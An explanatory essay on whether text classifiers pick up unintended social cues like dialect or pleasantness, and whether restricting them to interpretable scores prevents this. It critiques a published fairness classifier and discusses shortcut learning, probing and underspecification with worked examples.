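# Do text classifiers pick up unintended social cues, and does restricting them to interpretable variables prevent it?

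## What does it mean for a text classifier to pick a social dimension?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of categories. Examples include spam filters, systems that sort product reviews into positive and negative, and systems that flag abusive comments for a moderator. Developers can write the rules by hand, but Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, point out that handwritten rules are fragile, because "love" signals a good review unless "don't" comes before it. Developers usually collect texts, have people attach the correct category (the label) to each one, and run a learning algorithm that fits a rule to those examples.

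The labels used to train a text classifier don't specify which property of the text makes them right. A filter trained on comments marked "toxic" may respond to hostility, as its developers hoped, or to swearing, or to the writer's dialect. In *Using Word Embeddings Based on Psychological Studies of Fairness*, Izzidien and Stillwell (2021), who were building a classifier of fair and unfair acts, worried that ordinary training leaves the algorithm open to "choose" among the many social dimensions in language. Testing that concern requires first defining both "choose" and "social dimension".

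### From a sentence to a label

A filter that has to label the sentence "I don't trust him" as toxic or acceptable first passes it through an embedding model, a neural network already trained on large amounts of text. The model turns any text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. Izzidien and Stillwell used a model that produces 512 numbers per sentence. *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026), which sorts fragments of accident reports by their role in the accident, uses one that produces 1,024. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings, but a single number in an embedding usually has no meaning that a person could name.

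Next comes the linear head. It has one weight for each number in the embedding, plus a constant called the bias. It multiplies each number $h_i$ by its weight $w_i$, adds up the products and adds the bias:

$$z = w_1h_1 + w_2h_2 + \dots + w_nh_n + b$$

The sigmoid function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, then turns the sum into the probability that the text is toxic. If this is above 0.5, the filter outputs "toxic". This method is called logistic regression, and with an embedding of 1,024 numbers it has 1,025 adjustable values. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) describes applying a simple classifier of this kind to embeddings as the typical way to test how well they separate categories.

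Jurafsky and Martin give an example small enough to check by hand, in which a film review is classified using six features that a person designed. These include the number of positive words (3, with weight 2.5) and the number of negative words (2, with weight −5.0). The weighted sum is 0.833, which gives a 0.70 probability that the review is positive. Anyone can see what each weight is for. If 1,024 learned numbers replaced the six features, the arithmetic would work the same way, but the purpose of each weight would no longer be clear.

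So far the embedding model has stayed fixed, or "frozen", but fine-tuning changes it too. *From Perceptions To Evidence* (2026), which detects AI-written text in Turkish news, puts a linear head on top of a 768-number representation and then updates both the encoder and the head on the labelled examples. A head on a frozen embedding can only reweight what the embedding already contains, whereas fine-tuning can make a cue more or less prominent in the embedding itself. *Structuring occupational accident narratives* describes a trade-off in which stronger adaptation may separate the training categories better but damage features that would have helped on texts from elsewhere. The textbook *Natural Language Processing* (2026) warns that results from frozen embeddings do not establish how a fine-tuned model behaves.

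### Two senses of "social dimension"

A social dimension is a scale on which texts differ socially, and the phrase covers two rather different things.

A social dimension can refer to what a text describes. *Ten Social Dimensions of Conversations and Relationships* (Choi, Aiello and colleagues, 2020) uses ten concepts from decades of social science: knowledge, power, status, trust, support, romance, similarity, identity, fun and conflict. Crowdworkers marked which of these each of 8,691 sentences conveyed, most of them from the discussion site Reddit, and the researchers trained a separate classifier for each dimension. Their deep-learning classifiers reached an average AUC of 0.85, where AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random sentence with the dimension above a random sentence without it (0.5 is guessing). One sentence can convey several dimensions. For example, a film line in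 which a man thanks his employer for the opportunity to work conveys status, trust and support. However, annotators reached no consensus on any dimension for 41 percent of the sentences.

The dimensions also overlap with valence, or how pleasant or unpleasant a text is. For trust, scores from a simple rule-based sentiment tool alone gave an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.80 for all 343 hand-designed features together and 0.73 for a fine-tuned BERT, a widely used language model. A classifier labeled "trust" could therefore be detecting mostly pleasantness, and this would be hard to tell from its accuracy.

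The other sense concerns who seems to be writing. Dialect is the standard example, but gender, age and class also count. In *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*, Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) studied African-American English on Twitter by matching 59.2 million geo-located tweets with census data on the neighbourhoods they came from. Their model learned which words were associated with which demographics. The spelling "iont", for "I don't", was about 930 times as probable in the language the model associated with African-American neighbourhoods as in the rest. Constructions such as "I be tripping", where "be" marks a habit, were about 12 times as frequent. Blodgett and colleagues stress that the dialect is neither spoken by all African-Americans nor limited to them.

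"I don't trust him" and "iont trust him" describe the same relationship and differ only in who seems to be speaking. A filter that labels them differently has responded to a social dimension in this second sense. A list of concepts like the one Choi and colleagues used would not pick up the difference.

### When a cue is a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not the property the label is meant to record. Many papers call it a spurious feature.

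*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small neural network sorted similar new images easily. When the researchers moved the shapes, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned location instead of shape. At least three rules fitted the original images: shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. No test on similar images could have distinguished these rules. Geirhos and colleagues write that the choice of intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

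*Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2024) sorts shortcuts in text into occurrences of particular words, styles of writing, and concepts that a text mentions. To create a style shortcut, the researchers had a language model rewrite short texts from four emotion categories in formal or casual English, so that the formal share rose from none of the "neutral" texts to all of the "excitement" texts. A BERT model fine-tuned on these texts classified 89 percent of similar test texts correctly. When the link between style and emotion was reversed, its accuracy fell to 30 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The researchers deliberately made the shortcut very strong, so the size of the drop doesn't indicate how large the effect would be in ordinary data. But it shows that a classifier can rely on formality, a cue about the writer, instead of the content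 that the label concerns.

Researchers disagree about the exact definition. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but during deployment it carries none. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal definition. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) surveyed the literature and found very few papers that used the textbook statistical meaning, a correlation that is not causal. Researchers objected to a correlation for one of four other reasons: it was irrelevant to the task, it failed on new data, a human would not have relied on it, or it caused harm.

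For social cues, these reasons do not always apply together. Suppose that human moderators flag a dialect too readily, and that a filter trained on their decisions does the same. If the moderators continue to do this, the correlation between dialect and flagging also holds on new data, so the filter's use of dialect is not a shortcut under a definition based on failure in deployment. It is not a shortcut under a test of human-likeness either, because the moderators rely on the same cue. The only remaining objections are that dialect is irrelevant to what the label should record and that relying on it does harm. This is a good reason to define a shortcut by what the label should record rather than by whether the cue stops predicting the label.

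Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on the task. *BanglaDial-Abuse* (Sifat, 2026) contains 1,000 abusive sentences in Bangla, labeled by variety, with 250 each in the standard language and three regional varieties. Because every sentence is abusive, abusiveness cannot help a classifier predict the label, and dialect is what it should detect. In a toxicity filter, dialect would be a shortcut. Even a dialect classifier can use shortcuts. Sifat produced the sentences synthetically and cautions that a model might succeed by relying on only a few overly distinctive regional markers.

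### Correlated, encoded and used

"The classifier picked up dialect" can mean three different things, and evidence for one of them often passes for evidence of another.

Dialect may correlate with the label in the training data, with a larger share of comments labeled "toxic" in one dialect than in another. This correlation is a property of the texts and labels and does not depend on any model. Dialect may also be encoded in a text's embedding, meaning that one can infer the dialect from it. Finally, the classifier may use dialect, meaning that changing a text's dialect changes the prediction.

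A toy case shows how the last two differ. Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, one that rises with hostility and one that is 1 for African-American English and 0 otherwise. "I don't trust him" becomes (0.2, 0) and "iont trust him" becomes (0.2, 1). A head with weights 4 and 0 and a bias of −2 gives both sentences a sum of −1.2, or a 23 percent probability of being toxic. If the second weight is 1.5 instead, the first sentence stays at 23 percent but the second rises to 57 percent, enough for the filter to flag it. The embedding encodes dialect equally well in both cases, but only the head with the non-zero second weight uses it. A real embedding spreads a property over many numbers, but the same distinction applies. If $d$ is the difference between the two sentences' embeddings and $w$ is the head's weight vector, the sum changes by $w \cdot d$, which can be zero even when the dialect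 is easy to detect from the embedding.

Researchers usually test for encoding with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal numbers. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) probes for nationality, and lists as a limitation that probing shows a property can be recovered, not that the model causally uses it. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives two reasons for caution. The probe may have detected something that is only correlated with the property, and later stages of the model may never use the property.

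Finding out whether a model uses a property requires an intervention. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) recounts how Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 by removing a property from a model's representation and measuring how its behaviour changed. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a finer version on a language model that had to answer "True" or "False" to factual statements. They split the model's internal numbers into separate features and deleted 16 at a time. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13 percent of the answers, compared with 6 percent for features that ranked high for the probe alone and 1 percent for random ones. The gap between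 the first two groups narrowed to 12 against 8.5 percent when the researchers chose the features on half of the statements and tested on the other half. Features that rank high for a probe therefore have some effect on the output, but they are a poor guide to what drives it.

### What "choose" stands for

A text classifier "chooses" a social dimension when training leaves its predictions depending on that dimension. Training a linear head begins with some set of weights and a measure of error, the loss, which is large when the head gives the correct label a low probability. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to lower the loss. If a direction in the embedding that tracks dialect helps to lower the loss, the weights move towards it. Izzidien and Stillwell rightly put "choose" in quotation marks, because the program never compares dialect with hostility and prefers one. Bell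 and Wang note that infinitely many functions fit a fixed training set perfectly and that developers have only limited control over which of them the algorithm finds.

The worry about social dimensions then breaks up into three claims, and each can be true or false whatever the others are.

One claim is that several dimensions fit the labelled examples about equally well, so the labels don't determine which one the classifier picks. This claim is about a particular dataset, and it is false if the dataset has enough texts in which the dimensions predict different labels, such as friendly comments in the dialect and hostile ones outside it.

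It could also mean that the choice is arbitrary, so that nobody could predict from the data and the training method which dimension the classifier will pick. Even when the labels don't settle the choice, it could still be quite predictable, for instance if training reliably favoured whichever cue was easiest to extract. With a frozen embedding and the usual penalty on large weights, logistic regression has a single best solution, so training it again on the same data gives the same head, though it may still be the wrong one.

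The remaining claim is that replacing the embedding with named variables stops a classifier from choosing its own dimension, because it has nothing else to use. Named variables are inputs whose meaning a person has fixed in advance, such as a score for harm or for responsibility. Whether the claim holds depends on how the scores are computed. If the program that computes the harm score rates "iont trust him" as more harmful than "I don't trust him", the classifier still receives information about dialect through that score.

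## Where was the worry stated, and was it tested?

Izzidien, Fitz and colleagues (2022) make the remark about algorithms that "choose" in a single sentence of *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*, first released as a preprint in 2021. Their study is on another subject, using software to rate short descriptions of acts, such as "The boy hurt the girl", as fair or unfair. One of their methods trains a classifier on five scores with human-readable names. They defend it as easier to explain than training on whole embeddings, which leaves the choice of dimension to the algorithm.

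Izzidien (2021) described the same difficulty in an earlier study of single verbs, *Word vector embeddings hold social ontological relations*. A sentence can have emotional, moral, aesthetic and power-related dimensions, and people who train a classifier on legal documents often assume that it finds the right ones. To address this, both studies used psychology to set the dimensions in advance.

### Five factors turned into directions

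The psychology came mostly from the dictator game, an experiment in which one player receives money and decides how much to give to another, who cannot respond. Engel's meta-study of 20,813 trials had found that people gave more when the recipient was in need or had a legitimate claim. Izzidien and colleagues interpreted both as matters of responsibility and added four factors they thought people weigh when judging whether someone acted responsibly. This step is open to question because the games mostly measure what makes people share money, while the software has to predict whether an onlooker will call someone else's act fair.

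The researchers wrote a pair of opposite phrases for each factor:

| Factor | Positive end | Negative end |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | "it was very responsible" | "it was very irresponsible" |
| Emotion | "it was joyous" | "it was sad" |
| Public benefit | "it was beneficial to society" | "it was not beneficial to society" |
| Personal benefit | "it was beneficial" | "it was harmful" |
| Consequence | "was free to and rewarded" | "was sent to prison and punished" |

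Subtracting the negative phrase's embedding from the positive phrase's gives a direction $v_i$ in the embedding. The score of a sentence with embedding $s$ on that factor is the cosine similarity

$$\cos(s, v_i) = \frac{s \cdot v_i}{|s|\,|v_i|}$$

which is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The simpler method needs no training. It adds the five directions into one, $v = v_1 + \dots + v_5$, and labels a sentence fair if its cosine with $v$ is positive. The other method keeps the five scores separate and trains a logistic regression on the scores and labels of many sentences. In the paper's illustration, "the shopkeeper assisted the customer" has the scores (0.2, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3, 0.2) and the label "fair".

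The trained version is still a linear head on the embedding. With a weight $a_i$ for each score, its sum is

$$z = \sum_i a_i \cos(s, v_i) + b = \frac{s}{|s|} \cdot \left(\sum_i a_i \frac{v_i}{|v_i|}\right) + b$$

The term in brackets acts as the head's weight vector. Training can only build it from the five chosen directions, whereas a head on the full embedding can use any direction, so it can fit many more labellings.

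### What the scores rest on

Three contributors compiled 200 sentences, half fair and half unfair. Three other volunteers then labelled every sentence without further instructions, and every label matched the intended one. Choi and colleagues' annotators agreed far less often, so the 200 sentences were probably unusually clear cases.

Izzidien and colleagues report their results as F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. Precision is the share of sentences called fair that are fair, and recall is the share of fair sentences that the method finds. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the embedding model that produces 512 numbers, the summed direction found 73 of the 100 fair sentences and wrongly called 10 unfair ones fair. This gives a precision of 73/83, or 88 percent, a recall of 73 percent and an F1 of 79.8. The researchers repeated the tests with SBERT, a sentence-embedding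 model based on BERT.

| Method | F1, Universal Sentence Encoder | F1, SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| "it was fair" minus "it was unfair" | 55.2 | not reported |
| Sum of the five directions, untrained | 79.8 | 96.9 |
| Logistic regression on the five scores | 86.2 | 100 |

F1 doesn't count unfair sentences correctly rejected, so labeling all 200 sentences fair would score 66.7. The direction from "unfair" to "fair" scored less than that, although its accuracy of 63.5 percent was better than guessing. It identified only 45 of the fair sentences. (The paper swaps precision and recall, which doesn't affect F1.) In a sample of 36 sentences, "The man excused the visitor" received the lowest score, so a direction named for fairness can evidently measure something else. The authors suspect that "excused" mostly appears in texts about wrongdoing, since fair acts need no excuse.

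The perfect score in the table comes from a very small test. The paper reports "a test split of 1:7", which leaves 25 sentences for testing if it means one in eight, or 29 if it means one in seven. A classifier that is right 90 percent of the time would get 25 out of 25 in about 7 percent of such tests, and 29 out of 29 in about 5 percent. So at the 95 percent confidence level, the result only shows that accuracy on sentences of this kind is above roughly 89 or 90 percent.

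The results also do not establish that training helped. The untrained sum with SBERT classified 97 percent of all 200 sentences correctly, and at that rate it would classify 29 random sentences without a mistake about 41 percent of the time. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the trained version was 86 percent accurate, which fits four errors in 28 or 29 sentences. Four errors in 29 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 68 to 96 percent, and the untrained sum's 81.5 percent is near the middle of that range.

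### Fairness or pleasantness?

Izzidien and colleagues compare three methods, all of which use directions chosen by people. They report no classifier trained on the full embedding, the method that supposedly leaves the algorithm free to "choose". Their study therefore gives no evidence on whether such a classifier would have relied on the wrong dimension, or on whether the five scores prevented it.

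Adding the missing classifier would have shown little with these sentences, because their labels hardly separate fairness from valence. The "fair" sentences include "The groom serenaded the bride", "The nurse snuggled the baby" and "The workers savoured the food", which describe pleasant events where fairness isn't really at issue. The "unfair" ones describe murder, poisoning, rape and slander. Many of the verbs also appear in the list of "Do" and "Don't" verbs that Izzidien had tested earlier, where "picnic", "brunch" and "serenade" count as things to do. That may be how such verbs came to stand for fairness. None of the 36 sentences picked at random as illustrations is clearly fair but unpleasant, or pleasant but unfair, so a classifier that detected only pleasantness could score close to 100 on such a list.

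The five scores protect against this less than you would expect from their names. Izzidien and colleagues ran a principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that varies most across the sentences, then the next combination uncorrelated with it, and so on. With the Universal Sentence Encoder, the first four components accounted for 56, 18, 15 and 8 percent of the variance. With SBERT, the first accounted for 97 percent and the second for 2 percent, so the five scores behaved almost like a single score.

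This matters especially for the perfect result. Before training, the authors reduced the scores to as many components as it took to cover 95 percent of the variance. By their figures, that took four components with the Universal Sentence Encoder but only one with SBERT. The classifier that made no mistakes used SBERT, so it was a cut-off on a single number, and the names of the five factors don't show what that number measures. It could be fairness or equally valence, since "sad", "harmful" and "punished" are all unpleasant.

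Part of the collapse may come from the sentences rather than from SBERT. If the sentences describe only acts such as hugs and murders, all five scores will tend to rise and fall together. The scores might differ more on a sentence about a fine, which harms the person who pays it but may benefit society. The authors acknowledge that their factors overlap in meaning, and they suggest projecting sentences onto the space that the five directions span instead of adding the directions. But the trained version already works within that space, so projection would mainly help the untrained sum.

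The scores were more distinct with the Universal Sentence Encoder, but they didn't match their names very well. The responsibility direction placed 11 of the 18 unfair sentences in the sample on the responsible side, and the consequence direction placed most of the fair ones on the side of prison and punishment. The encoder also rated "responsible" as closer to "not responsible" (0.71) than to "irresponsible" (0.55), though "not responsible" and "irresponsible" mean nearly the same thing.

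The authors anticipated the objection that they had merely built a sentiment analyser, a tool that rates how positive or negative a text is. They compared the summed direction's scores on the 200 sentences with those of two such tools. The correlation was 0.66 with VADER, which looks words up in a dictionary of ratings, and 0.62 with a tool based on the language model RoBERTa. They concluded from this that their measure captures more than sentiment. They also list four sentences that VADER got wrong and their measure got right. VADER scored "The jury convicted the innocent" and "The army executed the innocent" as positive, "The man scratched the baby" as zero, and "The manager helped the bullied" as negative.

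This reply is weaker than it looks, because a tool that measured valence more accurately would classify all four examples correctly without any concept of fairness. Convicting or executing an innocent person is both unfair and unpleasant, and helping a bullied person is both fair and pleasant. VADER misjudged the valence because it adds up the scores of individual words and apparently counted "innocent" as positive. The RoBERTa tool already classified two of the examples correctly and rated the other two as mostly neutral.

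The correlations have a similar problem, since two imperfect measures of the same quality also correlate well below 1. Izzidien and colleagues don't report how strongly VADER and the RoBERTa tool correlate with each other on these sentences. If that correlation were also about 0.65, the fairness measure would look like a third sentiment tool. They also don't report how many of the 200 sentences a sentiment tool alone would sort correctly, which is the most obvious baseline.

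The earlier verb study comes closer to a real test. Its fairness measure reached F1 scores of 95.7 to 97.0 on 188 verbs and correlated with VADER at 0.66 to 0.72, or 0.85 on a shorter list. Izzidien then scored 18 stripped-down sentences by adding up their word vectors. "Boy kick baby" scored −0.006, just on the unfair side, and "boy help baby" scored 0.047. But "boy kick baby happily" scored 0.054, so adding "happily" raised the score slightly more than replacing "kick" with "help" did.

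The measure made two other mistakes. One was to class "boy kick baby away fire" as unfair, when Izzidien counted it as fair, presumably because the kick saves the baby. So in two of the three errors, the emotional tone of a word conflicted with the fairness of the act. These are only a few sentences, and adding up word vectors is much cruder than using a sentence encoder, so the later system might not make the same mistakes. Still, the 2022 study needed more sentences like these.

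In a follow-up, *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?* (2023), co-author Fitz applied the same five factors to embeddings of 1,536 numbers from a model based on GPT-3.5. Fitz divided the sentences' fairness scores into overlapping ranges, clustered the sentences within each range and linked clusters that shared sentences. The resulting graph had a fair region and an unfair region, and Fitz concluded that the model had developed a moral dimension. However, this method can only link clusters from overlapping ranges, so high-scoring and low-scoring sentences will end up far apart whatever the score measures. If the list has few borderline cases, there will be little to connect them. The study also didn't control for valence, so the two regions could just as well be pleasant and unpleasant.

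### The missing experiment

A mismatch test would separate the two explanations. It needs sentences from all four cells of this table, where "pleasant" means pleasant for the people directly involved:

| | Pleasant | Unpleasant |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair** | "The principal thanked the student" | "The court convicted the criminal" |
| **Unfair** | "The manager gave his nephew the job" | "The guard dehumanized the boy" |

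Izzidien and colleagues use the sentence about the convicted criminal to explain why a sentiment tool might fail, but it isn't one of the four sentences on which they compare their measure with the tools.

Izzidien and Stillwell (2021), in *The Golden Rule as a Heuristic to Measure the Fairness of Texts*, ran into the same problem with another method. They define a fair act as one that a person would accept if someone did it to them, and they test this by having a language model fill in a missing word. For "The police arrested the hacker", the model completed "A hacker would … wish to be arrested" with "never", which would make the arrest unfair. They avoided this result by asking instead whether a hacker is happy being hacked. But to ask that, one must already know that the arrest is a punishment for hacking, so the new question includes part of the judgment that the program was supposed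 to make.

Researchers would train the classifier only on sentences whose fairness and pleasantness agree, as the original study in effect did, and test it on sentences where they don't. One group of people would rate the sentences for fairness and another for pleasantness, because a person who gives both ratings may let one influence the other. Pairs such as "The jury convicted the innocent man" and "The jury convicted the guilty man" would be useful because both are unpleasant but only the first is unfair. With 200 mismatched test sentences, the margin of error would be at most 7 percentage points, compared with 18 for a test of 29 sentences.

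The main comparison is between a linear head on the full embedding and a linear head on the five scores, with the same embedding model and training sentences. Two more heads would help interpret the result. One would use only a valence score, such as "it was pleasant" minus "it was unpleasant". If that score works as intended, this head should do well on ordinary sentences and get nearly all the mismatched ones wrong. The other would use scores on five random directions, to test whether any benefit comes from the chosen meanings or just from having fewer inputs.

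If the full-embedding head had failed on the mismatched sentences and the five-score head had passed, the paper's claim would have had good support, at least for fairness and valence. If both had failed, valence would have affected the five-score head through the named scores. If the full-embedding head had passed, the restriction would have had nothing to prevent in this case.

The five-score head might fail because the negative end of its consequence factor is defined as "was sent to prison and punished". This definition will probably push a deserved conviction towards "unfair". Logistic regression could learn to ignore that score, but only if the training sentences favoured a weight near zero.

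To give each classifier head a reason to learn fairness instead of pleasantness, researchers could draw 5, 10 or 20 percent of the training sentences from the mismatched cells, where the two disagree, and measure how many each head needs. Izzidien and colleagues recommend repeating their study with thousands of sentences. If these were all like the serenade and murder examples, where fair acts are pleasant and unfair acts are unpleasant, a classifier could still fit every label by learning pleasantness alone.

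## Why do labels leave the choice open?

The labels on Izzidien and colleagues' sentences hardly separate fairness from pleasantness. This is an example of underspecification, in which several rules fit the training data equally well.

### Two cues that agree

Suppose a toxicity filter learns from 200 comments. Half are hostile, written in a dialect and labelled toxic by moderators. The other half are friendly, written in the standard language and labelled acceptable.

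| | In the dialect | In the standard language |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile** | 100 comments, all toxic | none |
| **Friendly** | none | 100 comments, all acceptable |

A rule based on these two cues needs an answer for each of the four cells, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The labels fix the answers in two cells, which leaves four rules:

| Flag a comment if it is ... | Friendly, in the dialect | Hostile, in the standard language |
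|---|---|---|
| hostile | accept | flag |
| in the dialect | flag | accept |
| hostile and in the dialect | accept | accept |
| hostile or in the dialect | flag | flag |

All four make no errors on the training comments or on test comments from the same source, because the same two cells are empty in both sets.

A few comments in the empty cells would help distinguish the two rules, provided their labels were correct. Suppose the cues agree in only 190 of the 200 comments, and the other ten are five friendly comments in the dialect and five hostile ones in the standard language. With correct labels, the hostility rule fits all 200 comments and the dialect rule fits 190, or 95 percent.

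Random labelling mistakes narrow that gap. If the cues agree in a share $a$ of the comments and a share $e$ of the labels is wrong at random, the hostility rule's expected lead in accuracy is

$$(1-a)(1-2e)$$

If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, the hostility rule matches 90 percent of them and the dialect rule matches 86 percent. If 30 percent are wrong, which is possible for a judgment that annotators often dispute, the figures are 70 and 68 percent. On a test of 100 comments, the hostility rule would then match an average of two more labels than the dialect rule.

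Labeling mistakes are more harmful when they correlate with the dialect. Suppose the moderators wrongly flag the five friendly comments in the dialect and label the other 195 correctly. Only 2.5 percent of the labels are wrong, but the rule "hostile or in the dialect" fits all 200, while the hostility rule fits 195. More comments labeled by the same moderators would only add evidence for the wrong rule.

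D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish structural failures from underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In a structural failure, the rule that scores best on data like the training data uses the unwanted cue, so removing the cue lowers measured accuracy. In an underspecified problem, a classifier with the right rule would score just as well as one that uses the cue, so the usual test gives no reason to prefer it.

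### How many labellings can a linear head fit?

An embedding offers hundreds of numbers instead of two cues. In the 1960s the information theorist Thomas Cover studied how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear head can reproduce without error. For $N$ points and $d$ adjustable weights, counting the intercept (the bias) as a weight, Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gives the number as

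$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{k=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{k}$$

This result is known as Cover's theorem. It assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that no $d$ of them are linearly dependent.

The toxicity example, with its four cells, is small enough to check. Two cues and an intercept make three weights, so a linear head can produce 2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If you draw the cells as the corners of a square, the other two labellings give one label to one diagonal pair and the opposite label to the other, and no straight line can separate the two pairs. All four rules that fitted the training comments are among the 14.

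*Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) gives a short proof. It adds one point to $N$ points that a head has separated. The old labelling can be extended with at least one label for the new point. Both labels work if the dividing surface can pass exactly through the new point while still separating the old ones, because a tiny shift then puts the new point on either side. Forcing the surface through a given point uses up one weight, so this happens for $C(N,d-1)$ labellings. Therefore $C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1)$, and applying this repeatedly gives the sum.

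Izzidien and colleagues had 200 sentences. For 200 points in general position, the theorem gives these numbers:

| Inputs to the head | Weights | Labellings it can fit |
|---|---|---|
| 512 numbers | 512 | all 2²⁰⁰, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ |
| Five scores and an intercept | 6 | about 5.1 × 10⁹ |
| One score and an intercept | 2 | 400 |

A head on 512 numbers can fit any labels on the 200 training texts, even labels assigned by coin toss. It could also fit the 200 given labels together with any labels on 312 more texts. A perfect fit to the training labels is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the head has learned the right rule.

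A head restricted to five scores can fit only about one in 3 × 10⁵⁰ of these labellings. Cover calls a new point ambiguous if heads that fit the training labels disagree about its category. With 200 training texts, every new text is ambiguous for a head that uses 512 numbers, but for a head that uses five scores and an intercept, a new text is ambiguous for only about 2.6 percent of the labellings that the head can fit.

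Those percentages assume that every labelling the head can fit is equally likely. Cover points out that the calculation doesn't account for the tendency of points in the same category to lie close together, or of training algorithms to place the boundary midway between the categories. Both tendencies make a head on a full embedding more dependable than the percentages suggest.

The restriction removes most rules, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily right. The count depends on the number of inputs, not on what they measure, so five scores on random directions would also leave 5.1 billion labellings. The SBERT classifier in the fairness study used a single number, which allows at most 400 labellings of 200 sentences, but this limit didn't establish what the number measured.

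A restriction can also remove the right rule. Suppose a fairness classifier has one score for how pleasant a treatment is and another for how well the recipient had behaved. Pleasant treatment is fair after good behaviour and unfair after bad behaviour, and the opposite holds for unpleasant treatment. This is one of the two diagonal patterns, so no weighted sum of the two scores can reproduce it. A third score for whether the treatment was deserved would fix this, but computing it would require most of the judgment that the classifier was supposed to learn.

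### Underspecification in practice

D'Amour and colleagues (2020) cite earlier work on this idea under the names "Rashomon sets" and "predictive multiplicity", which both refer to collections of models that perform about equally well but differ in other ways. They set out to show that the problem affects systems close to those in use.

The simplest example from D'Amour and colleagues is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, and only this difference can be estimated from the case counts. For example, $\beta = 0.5$ with $D = 4$ and $\beta = 0.35$ with $D = 10$ both give growth of 0.25 a day. But with the first pair of values about 15 percent of the population would be infected at the peak, and with the second about 36 percent. Their fits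 to the same early data predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

Geneticists often predict a trait with a weighted sum of genetic variants. Many variants nearly always occur together, so geneticists usually pick one from each cluster. In another example, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure, each with a different selection of variants, from data on a mostly British population. The predictors performed about equally well on other British people, but their performance varied far more on people the study classed as non-British. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. Every predictor was linear and every genetic input was named, but the British data were not enough to determine which variants would work elsewhere. The five fairness scores are also strongly correlated with each other, so they could have the same problem.

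D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT models that differed only in their random starting points. The models had similar test scores but relied on gender stereotypes to very different degrees.

Later work has tested which of the correlated cues a model uses. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) looked for surface patterns that correlated with the labels, then edited them out of the texts to see whether a model's predictions changed. Trained on the same data, BERT relied on nine of ten such patterns and RoBERTa on six. In a test on sentiment data, none of the patterns they found affected the model's predictions when edited out.

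### Where the correlations come from

A cue that the label isn't meant to record can come to correlate with the label in three ways. The label may produce the cue, a common cause may produce both, or someone may select the texts so that the two coincide.

Labels can produce cues when people write texts to fit them. One example is natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, note that crowdworkers who have to write a contradiction tend to negate the sentence they were given. In MNLI, a large dataset for this task, Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 2.86 between the word "never" and the label "contradiction". According to the survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), the link between negation and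 contradiction is absent from text people write under more natural conditions. A toxicity dataset could acquire a social cue in the same way if a company paid people to write toxic comments and they imitated the slang of a group they considered rude.

Zhou and colleagues describe a case in which professional beer critics write more formally than casual drinkers and also give lower ratings. Being a professional is a common cause of both, and the formal style doesn't itself lower the rating. A classifier that predicts ratings could still learn to treat formality as a sign of a low rating.

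Selecting which examples enter a dataset can create a correlation that doesn't exist in the wider population. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical dataset restricted to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do, horror will be correlated with high ratings in the dataset.

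The same can happen with dialect. Suppose that 20 percent of both the toxic and the acceptable comments on a site are in the dialect. Researchers collect toxic comments by searching for a list of insults, most of which belong to the dialect. The search finds 160 of the 200 toxic comments in the dialect, but only 160 of the 800 in the standard language. For acceptable comments, the researchers take a random sample. Half of the toxic comments in their dataset are then in the dialect, compared with a fifth of the acceptable ones, although every label is correct.

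All three processes can produce the same counts of labels and cues, so the counts alone don't show which process caused the correlation. But the cause affects when the correlation will stop holding. The link between negation and contradiction may disappear once people no longer write sentences on request, and the link between formality and low ratings may weaken if more casual drinkers start writing formally. A correlation caused by the insult search disappears as soon as the filter handles every comment on the site.

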